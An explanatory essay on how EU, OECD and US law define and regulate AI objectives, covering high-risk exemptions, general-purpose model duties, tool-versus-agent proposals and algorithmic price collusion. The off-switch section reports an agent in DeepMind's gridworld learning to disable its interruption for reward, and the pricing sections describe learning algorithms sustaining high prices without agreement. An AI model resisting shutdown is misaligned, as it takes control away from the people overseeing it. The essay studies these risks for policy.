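The European Union's AI Act exempts some systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" from its strictest rules. The exemption does not depend on whether a system has goals, and the Act's definition of an AI system assumes that every such system has objectives. Ideas about goals have more influence on the proposal to build narrow tools and restrict general agents. They also matter in competition law, which usually requires an agreement between sellers to establish collusion, because two pricing algorithms can reach high prices without one.

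### How "human-defined" left the definition

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles that defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries replaced that phrase with one that refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer says "human-defined".

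The OECD says the change reflects a scientific consensus. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, and implicit if it follows from rules that people wrote or if the system can learn new objectives. The OECD's examples include a self-driving system that obeys traffic rules but does not "know" its implicit objective of protecting lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The OECD also hoped the European Union and Japan would adopt a similar definition.

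These examples illustrate different senses of "goal". Protecting lives is the purpose of the people who made the car, and the car itself need not represent it. ChatGPT's objectives are supposed to be in the trained system, although its makers did not write them. The 2019 wording covered only objectives that people had defined, so the CoinRun agent's only objective was to reach the coin. Under the newer wording, moving right could count as an implicit objective. The OECD did not say that narrow systems learn objectives in this way, since its only example of learning is a general-purpose model, but the new definition does not rule it out.

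Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes, such as optimising a cost function or a cumulative reward. They describe implicit objectives as goals that an observer may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and which may come from the training data or from interaction with the environment.

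In the Commission's guidelines, an explicit objective is roughly a training objective, and an implicit one is close to goal-directed behaviour. The guidelines give no method for inferring an objective from behaviour, which is difficult because an observer can always invent an objective that fits. This rarely matters in practice, because the legal duties attached to a system do not depend on which objective is inferred.

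The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is external and is the use its provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. Whether it achieves that purpose also depends on the documents people give it and how the company fits it into its work. The Commission's distinction is the same as the one between what a system steers towards and what its makers want from it, and the Act bases most of its duties on the intended purpose.

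The guidelines' definition of an AI system depends little on goals, as their treatment of chess programs shows. One of their examples of "classical heuristics", a category they exclude because such programs do not learn from data, is a chess program that uses minimax search and hand-written evaluation rules. Yet this program contains an explicit test for checkmate, so its goal is easier to find than that of any trained network. A trained chess network is much more likely to count as an AI system, although researchers still disagree about whether it has a goal.

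The boundary is not entirely consistent, because the guidelines also list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that can make something an AI system. They also advise against applying the definition mechanically. Still, the main dividing line is whether a system learns or reasons, rather than only following rules written entirely by people. If the software at a German petrol station only follows a programmer's instruction to match every price cut, it may not be an AI system under the Act, even if it raises prices as much as a learning algorithm would.

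A system does not have to keep learning after release to meet the definition, so both a network with frozen parameters and a recommender that its owner retrains every night can qualify. But according to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

### Duties that follow the use

For most narrow systems, the EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply only if the system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that whether a system falls on the list depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of these uses. Having a person supervise the system makes no difference at this stage.

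The law can therefore impose different duties for two nearly identical systems, based on distinctions unrelated to what happens inside them. A program that estimates whether individuals will repay a loan is high-risk, but one that does the same for companies from their balance sheets is not. A pricing algorithm is high-risk if it sets life or health insurance premiums for individuals, but the list doesn't cover airline ticket pricing.

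A provider can exempt a system on the list if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples of such tasks include sorting school applications by the year group the child is applying for, and filing the documents in a visa application into fixed folders. A system that ranks the documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" does not qualify, because its output could affect the decision.

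This exemption covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, whether or not they have goals, so its use of "narrow" differs from the technical one. A program that only ranks job applicants does a single task and would be near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, but it is high-risk because the ranking influences who gets a job.

The exemption also has limits. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or work performance, is always high-risk if its use is on the list. A company also cannot escape the rules by dividing a hiring system into small procedural parts, because the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. It treats AI agents that coordinate with each other the same way.

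The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. In 2025 the Commission proposed that providers who use the exemption no longer have to register their systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the member states rejected this, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps a simplified registration requirement. Providers must also document their assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

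When the law relies on a self-assessment of intended purpose, it assumes that a system given a small task does only that task. Such an assessment can miss what the system has learned. Suppose an immigration office trains a program to return incomplete forms, which the draft guidelines accept as a narrow procedural task. If most of the incomplete forms in its training data came from one country, the program might learn to return complete forms from that country as well. Its intended purpose would still be procedural, but it would delay some applicants because of where they came from. An authority could object that the system influences decisions, but it would first have to notice this effect.

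### Manipulation, machines and off-switches

Some rules apply to a system's effects rather than its uses. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, one recommender changed its users' tastes as a means to more engagement and another did so as a side effect. In a real case, a regulator applying Article 5 would not have to decide which had happened. It would still have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that the harm was significant, and ordinary recommendations would rarely meet that test.

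Large platforms have further duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. They must assess the risks their services create for society, including those from the design of their recommenders, and take steps to reduce them. The 2026 amendment makes these assessments and audits the starting point for supervising AI systems that form part of a very large platform. This is probably a better way to deal with a recommender than trying to determine its goals, since the platform can measure what its users watch and how they respond.

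A system can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category to components that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes functions that serve only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cooley, adds that such functions are exempt from the high-risk rules only if their failure would not endanger anyone.

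The same amendment moved machinery, including many robots, out of the direct reach of most of the high-risk rules and into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Under that regulation, if a machine's control system can change its own behaviour by learning, the manufacturer must design the system so that the machine does not act beyond its defined task and area of movement. The rule does not mention goals, but it addresses a problem close to goal misgeneralisation.

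High-risk AI systems must also allow a human supervisor to interrupt them, for example with a stop button. This safeguard depends on the button working. In DeepMind's off-switch grid, one of two small agents learned to disable the interruption because doing so raised its average reward. A household robot whose training included interruptions and some way of preventing them might conceivably learn to do the same. The Act's general duties to manage foreseeable risks and test for robustness could cover this, but a company would have to think to test for it. That is less likely if everyone involved believes a narrow system cannot resist being switched off.

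### Duties that follow generality and computing power

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these do depend on what kind of system a company has built. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission first proposed a training threshold of 10²² operations, and that raising it to 10²³ means fewer models will qualify. The threshold is only a guide, so a model below it can still qualify if it competently does a wide range of tasks.

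The Act places further duties on providers of models that present "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Providers can comply by following a code of practice that the Commission endorses. The code requires them to assess risks including loss of human control over these models. No equivalent duty applies to a chess network or a pricing algorithm.

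The Act treats loss of control as a problem for general-purpose models, which is the closest it comes to implying that narrow AI has no goals. But legislators could reasonably draw that line without believing that narrow AI has none, because a system that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to escape control than one that can only change fares, whatever either of them is steering towards.

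California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so it does not cover narrow systems, however large.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened the gap between the two kinds of system for a while, because it postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties for general-purpose models:

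| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, companies that provide general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, but a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to the standards bodies, which missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies need and had published only one by then. The later date was still in place at the end of November, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on preparations for the impact assessments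 that some users of high-risk systems will have to carry out.

### Building tools instead of agents

Some people want the law to go much further and stop companies from building the most general systems. The idea of building "tool AI" instead goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared a safe AI to Google Maps. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it.

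The most developed version is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that a system with one or two of these to a high degree can be very useful and still be under human control. The danger comes from combining all three, which Aguirre thinks would make a system act less like a tool and more like a replacement for people.

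Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of three properties: high capability, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it does one kind of task and takes no action by itself. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Developers of systems with all three properties would need advance approval and would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Aguirre would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and systems that run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, at least until countries agreed it was safe to go further.

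Aguirre's argument does not depend on narrow systems lacking goals, so evidence that they plan is no objection to the proposal. Leela's chess network can represent a move it will make two turns later without becoming any harder to control, because it has no generality and no autonomy outside the game. A better objection is that the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) do not capture every kind of harm. A pricing algorithm has a good deal of autonomy, since it changes prices without anyone's approval, but it is neither general nor especially intelligent. A scheme that counts properties would regulate it lightly, even if it cost consumers a great deal of money.

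Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues, partly on economic grounds, that AI tools would become agents. If a person has to approve each trade a program recommends, a competitor who lets the program trade by itself will be faster and have lower costs. The same applies to an airline that changes thousands of fares a day. Companies will therefore tend to remove the human step once they trust the program enough.

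Gwern also argues that a system that can choose its own actions will be better even at tasks that only require an answer, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. Game-playing programs provide small examples. AlphaGo's search selects which lines of play to examine further, and the Sokoban agent learned to walk in circles when it needed more time to plan. A developer who wants the most accurate tool may therefore end up with something that acts like an agent, at least internally.

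Gwern argues convincingly that tools will become more autonomous, but less convincingly that they will become general. A trading program can act entirely by itself and still do nothing except trade. Commercial pressure also does not show that restrictions would fail. Governments restrict many profitable things, and Aguirre proposes laws because he does not expect companies to hold back by themselves.

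The boundary between tools and agents would still be hard to police. Anyone with a capable tool can write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out the output. This turns the tool into an agent with no further training, so a limit on training computation would not catch the change, and a limit on running speed would catch it only in very large systems. A law that permits tools and restricts agents would have to cover what people connect a model to as well as the model itself.

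### Regulating uses and effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that most of its risks arise from how people deploy it. In one of their examples, a language model helps to write a persuasive email but usually can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a more effective defence is to improve the filters and security checks that fraudulent emails have to get past.

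Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who can build powerful models. They think such limits would be hard to enforce as computation gets cheaper, and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could affect everyone. They prefer measures that make society more resilient, such as incident reporting and better-equipped regulators in each industry. They also say people can keep control of a system without approving each action, for instance by auditing it, monitoring it and building in limits that stop it when something goes wrong.

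They accept that a system can pursue its objective in an unwanted way, but they expect companies to find most such failures before using the system for anything important, because a system that behaves like that is a bad product. This is plausible when the failure is obvious and helps nobody, as with a boat-racing agent that goes round in circles, but less plausible when the unwanted behaviour is profitable. A platform has little commercial reason to check whether its recommender makes users easier to predict, and a seller has even less reason to complain about a pricing program that keeps prices high.

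Regulating how narrow systems are used has clear advantages over trying to establish what goals, if any, they have. Regulators can observe a use, and they already have staff who understand fields such as insurance and medical devices. But the approach works best when one party's use of one system causes the harm. If several sellers each lawfully use a pricing program to earn more, and prices rise because of how the programs respond to each other, it is hard to say which use was at fault.

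### Cartel law without a cartel

Competition law has to deal with this situation because it usually punishes sellers for agreeing to raise prices, not for the high prices themselves. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

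Under both laws, a seller may watch its rivals and respond to them. If one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, neither has broken the law, even if both expected this. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to begin a lawsuit unless some further fact suggests an agreement. One reason for the rule is that it would be difficult to order a business to ignore the prices around it. The requirement of an agreement is much older than computers, and it makes the state of mind of the people in charge central to most cases.

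When people agree to fix prices, using an algorithm to do it makes little legal difference. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed to use pricing software to carry out their plan.

Cases are harder when rivals buy the same program. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to set rents while the software is running, and may train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), however, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas Strip hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The hotels did not share confidential information through the software and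 were free to reject its recommendations, and the court held that their separate licences did not restrain trade.

When each seller has its own learning algorithm, there may be nothing resembling an agreement. The simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiments kept prices high without communicating or being told to cooperate. If this happened in a real market, each owner could truthfully say they had told their program to maximise their own profit. Calling the programs conspirators would not help much, because a court would then have to decide what counts as agreement between programs that are tables of numbers.

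### What California and New York changed

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends.

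The law also makes it easier to bring a case under California's competition statute. A plaintiff has to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help uncover agreements, since plaintiffs whose lawsuits survive the first stage can obtain the defendants' emails and code. But at trial, the plaintiff still has to prove either an agreement or coercion. The new provisions do not cover two shops whose separate programs learned to keep prices high, because the shops do not share an algorithm and nobody coerced anyone.

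New York went further, but its law covers only rented homes, not petrol, hotel rooms or goods sold online. The law took effect in December 2025 and applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can break the law without having discussed rents with anyone. This removes much of the difficulty in cases like RealPage's. The law might even cover a landlord's own program if that program gathered other landlords' advertised rents, although courts will have to decide how far the wording extends.

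New York's other 2025 law on pricing, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, instead requires most businesses that set individual prices using customers' personal data to say so next to the price. A shop whose algorithm charges everyone the same high price does not have to disclose anything.

So neither state has closed the gap for separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high. The US Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to stop "unfair methods of competition", even where there is no agreement, but courts have limited it. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the agency's order against petrol additive makers whose practices had made it easier to keep prices similar. The court required evidence of an agreement, or at least of anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. An owner who bought a program to set prices efficiently would have such a reason.

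### Testing the algorithm itself

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain kinds of pricing algorithm, which would avoid the question of intent. He would make it illegal to use a program that supports high prices by rewarding rivals who keep their prices up and punishing those who cut them. Courts look for an agreement because they cannot observe the strategies in people's heads, but an investigator can feed a pricing program invented market data and record what it does.

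This would base liability on strategy, meaning the choice of a price for its effect on a rival. But the evidence that simulated sellers use such strategies has weakened. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's tests, sellers usually cut their prices whether a rival had raised or cut its own. Such a program might pass Harrington's test because it does not reliably reward a rival's high prices, yet customers would pay just as much.

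In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest a test that does not require the regulator to identify a seller's strategy. The test measures the seller's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by charging different prices, given its rivals' prices at the time. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a seller at the monopoly price earns 0.34 per period and could have earned 0.41 by undercutting, so its regret is at least 0.07, or about a fifth of its profit. At the competitive price, its regret is zero because no other price would have earned more in that period. A regulator could estimate regret from the seller's own data without reading its code.

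A test for high regret would catch high prices whether a seller's algorithm punishes undercutting or never learned that undercutting is profitable. It would also fail programs that are bad at pricing, including those that charge too little. A regulator could treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, or could require sellers to use programs that pass. Under such a requirement, the regulator would not have to prove what any program was trying to do.
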